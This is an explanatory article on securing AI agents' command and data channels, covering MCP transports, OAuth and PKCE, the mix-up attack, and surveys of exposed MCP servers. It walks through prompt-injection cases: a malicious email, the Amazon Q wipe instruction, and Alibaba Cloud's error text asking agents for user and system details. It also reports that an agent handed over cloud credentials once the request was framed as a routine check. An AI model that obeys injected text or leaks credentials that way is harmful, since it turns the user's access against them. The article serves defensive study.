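# Security of command and data channels in deployed AI agents

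## What are an agent's command and data channels, and how can they be taken over?

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program, called the runtime, runs in a loop. The model takes in text and produces text. The runtime checks that output for requests for actions, such as sending an email or running a command, carries them out, and returns the results to the model for the next round. Each request is a tool call, and the program the runtime uses to carry it out is a tool.

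Agents can have access to a person's mailbox, files and online accounts, so it matters who can give them orders. A command channel is any path that carries orders to an agent or from the agent to a tool. A data channel is any path that carries information, such as web pages, emails or tool results, into or out of the agent. Securing these channels means controlling who can send on them, who can listen in, and what counts as an order. The last of these rarely comes up in most software, but it is the hardest part of securing agents because orders and information end up in the same text.

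### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types "summarise today's email and book the meeting" to an assistant running on a home computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a weather request to describe the loop that such assistants share. The email request goes through the same stages.

The message arrives at a gateway, the central process that accepts connections and passes orders on. The gateway checks the sender, for instance against a list of approved accounts. It also accepts automatic events, such as scheduled jobs or notifications from other services. The runtime then assembles a system prompt, the text that precedes every request. This prompt contains the agent's instructions, notes from its stored memory, the recent session history and a description of each available tool. The runtime then sends the model a list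 of messages, starting with the system prompt and the user's message.

The model first outputs a tool call that names the mail tool and gives today's date as an argument. The runtime runs the tool and appends the result to the list, which now contains the full text of every email that arrived today, including those from strangers. The whole list goes back to the model. The model then outputs a call to the calendar tool, and the runtime may pause to show the user an approval prompt. Once the meeting is in the calendar, the model writes a closing summary and the gateway delivers it.

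Two other channels are relevant to this request but don't appear in it. The first is the control panel, where the operator chooses the model, connects the tools and decides who may talk to the agent. The second is the agent's memory, where the agent may save a note (such as "the user prefers afternoon meetings") that will be included in later system prompts.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. It has three roles. The host is the application that the user sees and that runs the model. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component that connects the host to a server, and the host creates one for each server. A client asks its server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected parameters. To use a tool, the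 client sends the tool's name and the arguments, and the server returns a result. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers.

That rule keeps the mail server from reading the calendar, but both servers' descriptions and results still appear together in the model's message list. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

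### What to ask of each channel

Controlling who may send on a channel requires both authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which decides what that party may do. A system can get one right and fail at the other. In the same four agents, for example, a person whom the gateway had correctly accepted could extract the contents of another user's session.

A message has integrity if it arrives as its sender wrote it, and confidentiality if nobody else can read it on the way. On the web, encryption provides both. It relies on a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name, so the certificate also authenticates the server.

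In ordinary programs, it is mostly settled in advance whether the receiver treats a message as an order. A mail reader, for example, displays a message and does not carry it out. An agent may treat messages as orders on one channel but not on another, and on some channels nobody can be sure which it will do.

| Channel | Who may send on it | Who else might read or alter the message | Does the receiver treat it as an order? |
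|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Anyone the gateway accepts | The messaging service that carries it | Yes |
| Control panel | Anyone who can log in, or anyone who can reach it if it has no login | Anyone on the network path, if it lacks encryption | Yes, and the model plays no part |
| Tool description | The author of the tool or MCP server | Anyone who gains control of the server | Often: it enters the model's context beside the instructions |
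| Stored memory | The agent, and any program that can write to the files | Any program with access to the files | Often: it returns in later system prompts |
| Tool call | The runtime, and anyone else who can reach the tool | Anyone on the network path, if it lacks encryption | Yes |
| Approval prompt | The runtime asks and the user answers | Malicious software on the user's machine | Yes: the answer releases or stops the action |
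| Tool result | The tool, and everyone whose text the tool fetches | Anyone on the network path, if it lacks encryption | It should not, but the model may |
| Final reply | The model, through the gateway | The messaging service | No, though software may act on links in it |

An approval prompt can fail to protect the user even though a human answers it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, recommends but does not require that applications ask for confirmation and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that private data does not leak unnoticed. A client often decides whether to ask at all from hints that the server supplies, such as a flag marking a tool as read-only, and a hostile server can set that flag on a tool that deletes files. Clients must therefore treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, but in a March 2026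 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the standard's maintainers conceded that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Pirch and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue, in which users who face too many prompts grant broad access to avoid them.

A single hostile message can have a lasting effect if it enters an agent's memory, because text stored there influences later, unrelated requests. Pirch and colleagues found that, once installed, a malicious skill (an add-on package of instructions and sometimes programs) could write directly into the memory of three of the four agents. The test did not apply to the fourth.

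An agent's reply can also leak private data. The security company PromptArmor found a way to extract data through link previews, the small summaries that apps such as Telegram and Discord show when a web address appears in a chat. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes how hostile text leads the model to write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address. The messaging app fetches the page to create the preview, which sends the data to the attacker's site before anyone clicks.

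### Takeover by connection and takeover by content

An attacker can direct someone else's agent in two ways, and a defence against one may be useless against the other.

In a takeover by connection, an unauthorised party connects to a channel, or steals the credential for it, and sends orders directly. The risk depends heavily on where a tool runs. A host can start an MCP server as a process on the same computer or reach one over the network. A networked server needs the same protections as any other web service, and its operator may forget them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that gave agents access to a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use and had left out authentication. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, with names,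 email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Such an attack doesn't require a model, since any program can send the messages an MCP client would. The remedies are well understood. They are a login, a restricted network and, for access to users' accounts, OAuth, the web standard that lets a user authorise a program to act on their account at another service without sharing the password.

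An attacker can take over an agent without connecting to it by placing text in data the agent reads, which the model then follows as an order. This technique, called prompt injection, works because models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from other text. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the agent fetches rather than from its user. In the email example, someone sends the user a message containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The gateway still accepts only the rightful user, and every login and encrypted connection works as intended, because the attacker only has to send an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers cite a demonstration that combines a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP server for the calendar and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. They attribute most of the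 danger to the tool that runs code. If an agent has unrestricted power to run commands, a single injected instruction can make it give up its data, whether or not it uses MCP.

Attackers can also combine the two, using a credential to plant text that the agent will read as an instruction. In July 2025 someone obtained a token, a string that grants access to whoever presents it, for the release process of Amazon Q, a coding agent. Amazon had given the token more access than it should have had. The intruder used it to insert an instruction for the agent to wipe the user's system and delete cloud resources, and Amazon shipped the text in an official version that stayed available for two days. According to the company's account in TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, a syntax error would have kept the instruction from working. The token gave the attacker access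 only to the release process, and the rest of the attack relied on the agent following the text.

### The confused deputy

Takeover by content resembles a problem that computer scientists described decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Administrators gave the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

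No access check had malfunctioned. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the administrators and whoever ran it, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that somebody tricks into using that access on their behalf. Hardy favours fixing this with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and a file name alone would not give access to any file.

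An agent that reads email is the same kind of deputy. It acts with the user's authority over the mailbox while reading text from people who have no such authority. Hardy's user could only choose which file the compiler wrote to, but someone who sends an email with injected instructions can try to make the agent take any action its tools allow.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, he argues, but a model has no firm line between instruction and data on which to base a repair. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. He recommends limiting the damage with a rule that came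 out of an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule also restricts useful work. If the details of a meeting are in a stranger's email, an agent that has just read them may no longer write to the calendar on its own, so the user has to approve the step by hand.

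### The Alibaba Cloud case

A case from December 2026 shows unusually clearly that where a message comes from and whether to obey it are separate questions. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, supplies a command-line tool that customers or their agents can use to manage servers. On 1 December, a developer posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that calls to several of the company's services had begun to fail after about an hour of normal use, and that some had returned about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to an AI agent instead of an answer.

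According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" that needed information from the client, though the developer's queries required none of it. It requested the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address in the user's settings for Git (a program for tracking changes to code), and the location of the project's code. It also requested the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools.

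An error message is a good place for such a request, because it is reasonable for a model to follow the instructions in an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's guidance on tools recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. Alibaba's tool is a separate program, not an MCP server, but the same reasoning applies to any agent that runs commands.

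The developer first suspected that someone was tampering with the connection, so he tested for it. A separate program that verified the server's certificate received the same text, and the certificate was valid for Alibaba's own domain. His computer had no extra certificate that would have let an intermediary rewrite the traffic. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, adds that the response depended on the exact string the official tool uses to identify itself. A different program that sent this string also received the odd text, and changing the version number in the string restored normal answers. These checks come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company soon confirmed that the text was its own.

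In a statement on 2 December, Alibaba Cloud said the text was a security countermeasure. According to the company, a user's rapid calls through an AI agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The company said it wanted these details only to recognise attacks more accurately. It promised to use such countermeasures in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The Hacker News points out that this does not fully explain the behaviour, because a single request with the right identifying string also returned the text. The developer sent none of the requested information. No agent is known to have sent any, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

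The certificate proved that the message came from Alibaba Cloud, and encryption prevented others from reading or altering it. The company has the right to refuse a request to its own service, but it has no authority over the customer's agent, and none to order a report on the customer's computer. A rule of obeying only trusted servers would have failed in this case, because the customer had chosen the provider, installed its official tool and reached its real servers.

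## How are the connections between agents and tools secured?

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages between client and server, and the messages mean the same thing on both.

### Local and remote servers

On the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a child process on the same computer. The two exchange lines of text over that process's standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes. The transport has no login, and it opens no network port, so outsiders cannot connect to it over the network. The server normally runs with the user's access to files and takes any keys it needs from its environment, the settings it receives at startup. Zhou and colleagues place such a server inside the same trust boundary as the application that launched it.

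The safety of this transport therefore depends on which program the user installs. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% contained instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity. A malicious program installed this way has the same access as the user as soon as it starts, before the model has read anything.

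The other transport, Streamable HTTP, is for servers that run independently and accept many clients at a web address, so these servers need the same protections as any web service.

Developers can also run an HTTP server on the user's own computer, but a malicious website may still reach it through an attack called DNS rebinding. The user visits the attacker's website, and the attacker then changes the site's domain name to point to the user's machine. The browser still treats the two as one site, so a script on the page can send commands to the local MCP server. The browser attaches an Origin header, which names the site the script came from. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check this header and refuse invalid origins. It recommends, but does not require, that local servers accept connections only from their own machine and that all servers authenticate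 every connection.

### An OAuth authorization, step by step

Suppose the assistant from the email example needs a calendar tool on a remote MCP server. OAuth adds an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) gives most of the reasons for them.

**Discovery.** The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a file that identifies the authorization server. The client then fetches the authorization server's own description, and must stop if that server doesn't advertise PKCE, the protection against stolen codes explained below. The MCP server's refusal should also list the scopes the request needs, which are named permissions such as reading files, so that the client doesn't ask for more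 access than it needs. If the refusal lists none, the client requests every scope in the MCP server's published list.

**Client registration.** The authorization server has to know which program (the client) is requesting access and where to send the answer. If the client and server have no earlier relationship, the preferred method is a client ID metadata document. The client's ID is the web address of a file that lists the client's name and its permitted redirect addresses, where the browser may deliver the answer. The server fetches the file and rejects any redirect address that is not in it. Without this check, an attacker could send the user a login link in the client's name that delivers the answer to the attacker. The check is weaker for desktop applications because they receive the answer on the user's own computer, where another program can impersonate them. The specification recommends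 showing the user an extra warning in that case.

**User consent.** Before opening the browser, the client generates a random string called the verifier and keeps it secret. It then computes a challenge from it with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but infeasible to reverse:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The client opens the authorization server's login page and passes along its ID, the challenge, the scopes and the address of the MCP server it is requesting access to. The user logs in and approves or refuses the request. The client never receives the password, and it should get only the access that the user has approved.

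Consent can fail when an MCP server acts as an intermediary to another service, such as GitHub. The server may use a single client ID with that service for all its users. If GitHub remembers that a user approved this ID, it may not ask again, and an attacker who registers a new client with the MCP server could exploit the earlier approval. The server would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. MCP therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent for each automatically registered client before forwarding the request.

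**Code exchange.** Once the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser to the client's redirect address with an authorization code. The client sends this code back to the server with the verifier. The server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge it received earlier. With this mechanism, called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the verifier. Zhou and colleagues explain that MCP relies on this one-time secret because its clients often run on users' own machines, where they cannot reliably protect a permanent one.

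Each MCP access token is meant for one server. The client names that server in both its login request and its token request, using a field called a resource indicator. The authorization server can then record the named server as the token's audience. An MCP server must reject any token issued for a different audience. Without this check, a malicious calendar server could use the token it received to read the user's mail on another server. For the same reason, an MCP server that calls another service must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the client's. The resource indicator only helps if the authorization server supports it, though clients must send it either way. A stolen token still works at its intended server until it expires, so the specification recommends short lifetimes.

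### How the specification changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers negotiate their own methods (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). Zhou and colleagues link this omission to MCP's origins as a tool for local integrations. But that version already included an HTTP transport, so developers could put servers on the network before the standard specified authentication or authorization.

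The MCP version of 26 March 2025 added authorization based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this first among the version's major changes. The version required PKCE for all clients and recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself automatically with an authorization server it has never dealt with. The reason given was that clients cannot know all possible servers in advance and that manual registration would put users off. In the worked example, the MCP server also issued the tokens, so anyone who built a tool this way had to build a login system too.

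The 18 June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer required MCP servers to authenticate users or issue tokens, because a dedicated authorization server would do both (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to send resource indicators, which were meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Servers now also had to check that access tokens were issued for them.

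The 25 November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made client ID metadata documents the preferred method for clients and servers with no earlier relationship, and kept dynamic registration mainly for compatibility with older systems. In January 2026, the June version was still more widely implemented, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026).

The maintainers published the final specification for the current version on 28 July 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms. The version's most important security change is a check on which authorization server sent a response, needed to prevent the mix-up attack described below. Clients must also store their credentials separately for each authorization server and register again if an MCP server moves to a different one. Clients that register dynamically must declare their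 application type, because authorization servers had been rejecting desktop programs they mistook for websites. The remaining authorization changes clarify how to find an authorization server, request longer-lasting access and add permissions without losing earlier ones.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also deprecates dynamic registration, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds nothing fundamentally new in these changes, since OAuth deployments had dealt with the same problems for years. The maintainers were mostly working out how to apply known protections when one agent connects to many unrelated services.

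### What is optional and what is required

The MCP specification has made authorization optional in every version since March 2025, including the current one, but anyone who implements its authorization scheme must follow certain rules. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, describe OAuth 2.1 as the mandatory framework for HTTP-based authentication from that date.

| Provision in the July 2026 version | Status |
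|---|---|
| Having any authorization | Optional |
| Using the OAuth scheme when an HTTP implementation supports authorization | Recommended |
| Using the OAuth scheme on stdio | Advised against |
| Authenticating every connection to an HTTP server | Recommended |
| Checking the Origin header | Required of HTTP servers |
| Using PKCE | Required of clients within the OAuth scheme |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required of clients within the OAuth scheme |
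| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required of MCP servers within the OAuth scheme |

A remote server can therefore let anyone call its tools without breaking a requirement, although this ignores a recommendation. About two in five of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no authentication. MCP also cannot enforce its security principles on developers at the protocol level. Model Context Protocol (2024) acknowledged this at launch, and Model Context Protocol (2025) repeated it a year later.

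### The mix-up attack

In OAuth's original design, the response that carries the authorization code does not identify the authorization server that sent it. *RFC 9207* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) describes how an attacker can exploit this to make a client send a code to the wrong server.

Suppose a user has an honest calendar server and adds a malicious recipe server, whose operator also controls the authorization server for it. The attack can then run as follows:

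1. The user starts to log in to the recipe server.
2. The malicious authorization server redirects the browser to the calendar's authorization server, with a request in the assistant's name.
3. The user sees a genuine login page and a familiar application, and approves.
4. The calendar's authorization server sends a code to the assistant.
5. The assistant treats this as the end of the recipe login, so it sends the code to the malicious authorization server.
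6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the user's calendar.

PKCE doesn't stop this, because the attacker can copy the assistant's challenge into the redirected request, and the assistant later sends the matching verifier with the code.

The remedy is the issuer parameter, a field in the response that identifies the authorization server. The client records the expected authorization server before it opens the browser, then compares it with the issuer named in the response. In the example, the client has recorded the recipe server's authorization server but the response names the calendar's, so the client discards the response without sending the code anywhere. The issuer parameter has no cryptographic protection against tampering. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett argue that it needs none here, because an attacker who could alter the response would already have the code.

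A client that uses only one authorization server is not vulnerable to the attack. Agents are more exposed because a single client often connects to many servers run by different parties, and an attacker may only have to persuade the user to add one more. The maintainers gave this pattern as the reason such attacks are more prevalent in MCP when they announced the release candidate on the Model Context Protocol blog. OAuth has another defence, in which the client uses a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber (2026) explains in *SEP-2468*, the proposal for the new check, that this defence cannot work with client ID metadata documents because a fixed file cannot list every authorization server a client might use.

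The July version requires clients to check the issuer if the response names one, but only advises authorization servers to name it. If the calendar's authorization server omits the issuer, and the malicious server has not advertised that it sends one, the client continues and the attack still succeeds. The maintainers expect to make the issuer parameter mandatory in a future version.

### What OAuth leaves unprotected

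OAuth controls which clients may use a server on a user's behalf, but a malicious server can pass every check above and still plant instructions in its tool descriptions or results. Maloyan and Namiot examined this risk in January 2026. They used the December 2024 version of the specification, which did not yet include OAuth, but a login would not fix the three weaknesses they identified.

A server declares its own capabilities, and the client has no independent way to verify them. A server that at first offered only documents could later send requests to the user's model.

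Such requests used a feature called sampling, which let a server send a prompt to the model through the client. The server could label its text as coming from the user. Maloyan and Namiot checked three applications, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and none showed users which prompts came from a server and which were their own.

When an agent connects to several servers, their results share the model's context, so text from one server can cause the model to call tools on another or to send data to a server the user did not intend it for.

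To measure how much these weaknesses matter, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two existing tests of prompt injection, and wrote 137 themselves. The tools ran on five MCP servers. Four handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the fifth was built to be hostile. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they ran the same attack texts against the same models with equivalent tools, using direct function calls instead of MCP.

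Overall, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. The success rate rose most for attacks that spread between servers, from 19.7% to 61.3%. Attacks through sampling, which had no equivalent without MCP, succeeded 67.2% of the time. Even when only one server was malicious, the success rate rose from 47.8% with a single server to 78.3% with five. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between results with and without MCP is more informative because both set-ups used the same models.

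Maloyan and Namiot then added their own extension, AttestMCP, which requires servers to present a signed certificate listing their capabilities and to authenticate each message with a cryptographic code. It also labels sampling requests with the server they came from and asks the user before data moves from one server to another. With the extension, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

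| Attack | MCP alone | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fetched material | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread between servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The effect on ordinary work is less clear. In a separate comparison, asking the user about each transfer between servers left cross-server attack success at 31.7% and cut task completion from 94.2% to 87.4%. Banning such transfers reduced attack success to 8.7%, but agents then completed only 61.8% of tasks. Maloyan and Namiot describe the extension as asking the user, yet they report 8.7% attack success for it, the same as for the ban. They don't explain the discrepancy. If the lower figure did come from a ban, much of the improvement came from a restriction that also prevented useful work.

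The true attack success rate may also be higher than 12.4%, because Maloyan and Namiot did not test attacks designed to get around the extension and assumed that users read approval prompts carefully. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to instructions in material that the agent had legitimately fetched, and say no protocol can prevent such attacks.

The July 2026 revision addresses part of this. It deprecates sampling, and developers whose servers need a model should now connect directly to a model provider. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). A server can now ask for input only when replying to a client's request, so it cannot prompt the user or the model unprovoked. The revision does not add certificates for a server's capabilities or require consent before data moves between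 servers.

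## How many agent connections are open to strangers?

Nobody has a full count, but thousands of MCP servers on the public internet describe their tools to anyone who asks. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 with no authentication, about 41% of the live servers they located. The number of these that could do real harm is harder to determine because most surveys don't assess it.

Researchers usually start with a search engine for internet-connected machines, such as Shodan, FOFA or Censys. These services contact addresses across the internet and store the replies, which researchers can search for text typical of MCP. They then send each candidate the message that opens an MCP session. If the server replies correctly, they can request its list of tools. Most researchers stop there, because calling a tool on a stranger's server could reveal private records or delete something. Wiz's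 *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* points out that a well-built server can show its list to everyone and still refuse anonymous calls. In most surveys, then, "exposed" means that a server gave its tool list to an anonymous client.

### The first counts

The security company Knostic published an early count in July 2025. Its researchers found 1,862 MCP servers using more than 100 Shodan filters, according to Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*. They checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without credentials. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* later wrongly extended this result to all 1,862, reporting that none required authentication. Even the result for the 119 is less striking because Knostic had looked for servers that answered a handshake without credentials, so servers that required a login first would rarely have entered the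 sample.

The security company TrendAI has counted exposed MCP servers twice. It found 492 with neither client authentication nor encryption in July 2025, and its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 1,467 exposed servers a few months later. If TrendAI searched the same way both times, its counts are better evidence of growth than a comparison of different companies' totals. Most of the 1,467 servers still used an older HTTP transport that MCP had already deprecated.

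In December 2025, the security ratings company Bitsight reported roughly 1,000 servers that listed their tools without requiring authorization. Bitsight's records contain hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test. According to Cruz in *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, the team tested only likely candidates, such as those with "mcp" in the hostname, and tried three common paths on each. The scan would have missed a server at an unusual path. The total is lower than Knostic's five months earlier, but the methods differ too much to conclude that the number of servers fell.

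Bitsight's scan also found more than 1,100 apparent honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks. They all returned the same session identifier. The few that Cruz sampled could not complete a handshake, but a less careful survey might have counted them as real servers.

Censys began its own scans for MCP on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services at 8,758 internet addresses, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, and by 6 May the total had passed 21,000. Much of that increase probably came from a new scanner filling its database. The total also depends on whether services or addresses are counted, since a single address hosted 177 services. Of the first 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool. Censys did not call any of the tools or report how many services required a login.

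### How many have no login

Bitsight counted only open servers, so its total doesn't give the share of servers that are open. Zhou and colleagues also counted protected ones. They collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, of which 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these and found one that was not a real MCP server.

Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and the remaining 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, which an operator hands out in advance. The open share may be somewhat too high. A server counted as live only if it returned a valid MCP-style response to the opening message, and some protected servers may send only a refusal, which would have excluded them from the count.

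Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports a more recent and higher figure, with 53% of 8,774 remote servers lacking authentication. This comes from one engineer's blog and uses data from AllMCPs, a server directory. The figure covers a different population of servers, so it is weak evidence that the problem has grown since May.

### What an open server gives away

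Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was the internal customer database described earlier. Anyone who found its address could read its more than 5,000 records without entering a password, exploiting a software flaw or deceiving a model.

The owner of such a server may not notice a stranger using it. Wiz explains that the server typically fetches data with its own stored credentials, no matter who is asking. The database behind it receives an authorised, well-formed request, so no failed login sets off an alarm.

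Wiz called some tools but avoided any that might change data. It found MCP in 80% of cloud environments, and about one in six of those had at least one server exposed to the internet. Of the exposed servers, about 70% gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, 42% returned real data when called, and 10% exposed a sensitive system. Wiz does not say how many servers these percentages describe. Still, the drop from 70% to 10% suggests that counting open tool lists can greatly overstate the number of dangerous servers.

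The exposures in that 10% can be serious. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance. Others gave callers access to a language-model agent that could run commands. One of these agents refused to show its cloud credentials when Wiz asked directly, but returned them when Wiz presented the request as a routine check.

Other surveys have had to infer the risk from tool names. Censys classed 1,056 services as giving direct access to databases and 687 as offering control of a computer, including about 90 with tools named "run_command" or similar. One server seemed to offer a company's production settings and API keys, but Censys judged it most likely a decoy or a test.

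GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a June 2026 search for servers deployed with one popular Python tool. The team probed nearly 62,000 endpoints and found 2,305 open servers, or 2,045 after removing duplicates. Some advertised tools for placing live stock orders or querying patient databases. Three servers on home internet connections in Spain, Poland and Romania offered control of household devices. GuidePoint did not call any of these tools, so some may not have worked.

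### Flaws behind the login

A server that uses OAuth can still let in the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine types of flaw, using their own accounts and stopping before they touched anyone else's data. All 119 servers they could test had at least one flaw. They report 325 flaws, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

The most common flaws were in dynamic client registration and affected 115 of the 119 servers (96.6%). On 114, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker could therefore register a client that redirects to their own website and send a user its login link. The login page is genuine, but if the user approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's program generated the verifier. Twelve servers accepted client IDs that nobody had registered.

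A second group of flaws, on 102 servers, weakened the protections for clients that run on users' own machines. On 81 servers, the client could omit PKCE or use a weak version that sends the verifier in the open. On 72, the approval page did not show where the authorization code would go, so a user could unknowingly approve sending it to a malicious program on the same computer.

Eighteen servers that act as intermediaries to other services also had flaws. Twelve required PKCE from their own clients but did not use it with the other service. Seven stored the final return address in a field that an attacker could edit, then sent the authorization code to whatever address the field contained.

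The remaining flaws, on 34 servers, were familiar OAuth mistakes. Twenty-eight servers accepted redirect addresses that did not match the registered one, six allowed a code to be used twice, and three failed to protect the value that ties a login response to the request that started it.

The 96.6% flaw rate does not apply to OAuth servers in general, because the researchers needed servers that offered dynamic registration to automate their tests. Only 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised it, and most of those were also excluded. Some were duplicates or failed to run, and 316 were behind strict company access controls. If those 316 were better secured than the rest, leaving them out raised the flaw rate.

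These flaws are also less dangerous than having no login, because the main attacks require a user to open a link and approve a request. Ordinary web logins have such flaws too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE seems to be weaker on MCP servers, though. Researchers could bypass it on 68% of the servers in the MCP test, compared with 43% of the providers that supported it in the earlier study.

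### Four scans in July 2026

Unlike most surveys, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) involved sending test attacks to live servers. Padilla, an independent researcher, ran four scans between 15 and 24 July, using candidates from eleven sources, including search engines, code repositories and MCP directories. The scans confirmed 640 distinct servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Many servers without OAuth use a fixed token or an API key, so this is not the rate of unauthenticated servers, as the paper calls it at one point. Padilla recorded the number of servers needing no credential at all in only one scan, which found 106 of 464 (23%). The selection of servers also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla left out servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, and says the tests covered only servers with no authentication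 requirement, so a server that enforced OAuth from the first message had little chance of being included.

The tests revealed 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, and Padilla checked each one by hand. One server let an agent search a collection of documents and passed the search text straight into a database query. When Padilla added a condition that is always true to the search text, the server returned a much larger response, which showed that outsiders could change the query. Requiring a login would have kept strangers from reaching this flaw but would not have fixed it. At the time of writing, 19 of the 68 vulnerabilities were public and 49 were still under embargo to give developers time to fix them.

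Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished software and servers on developers' laptops. Attackers have less time to exploit a short-lived server, but its owner is harder to warn, and the same faulty code can reappear at another address. The servers that Padilla rated most dangerous tended to last longer. Of these 41 servers, 9 (22%) disappeared over the same three days.

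Padilla also reports 687 tools that run shell commands without a login. Censys had already published the same number, but for services whose tool names suggest control of a computer. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Padilla's figure should not count as separate evidence.

### Why the figures cannot be combined

The surveys by Censys and by Zhou and colleagues evidently measured different things, since about nine in ten of the services in Censys' first count listed tools. Applying Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% to Censys' 21,000 servers, which gives about 8,500, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many are open.

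| Survey | Source of the servers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Shodan | Servers that answered without credentials | 1,862; all 119 checked listed their tools |
| Cruz | Likely candidates from Bitsight's records | Servers that listed tools without authorization | About 1,000 |
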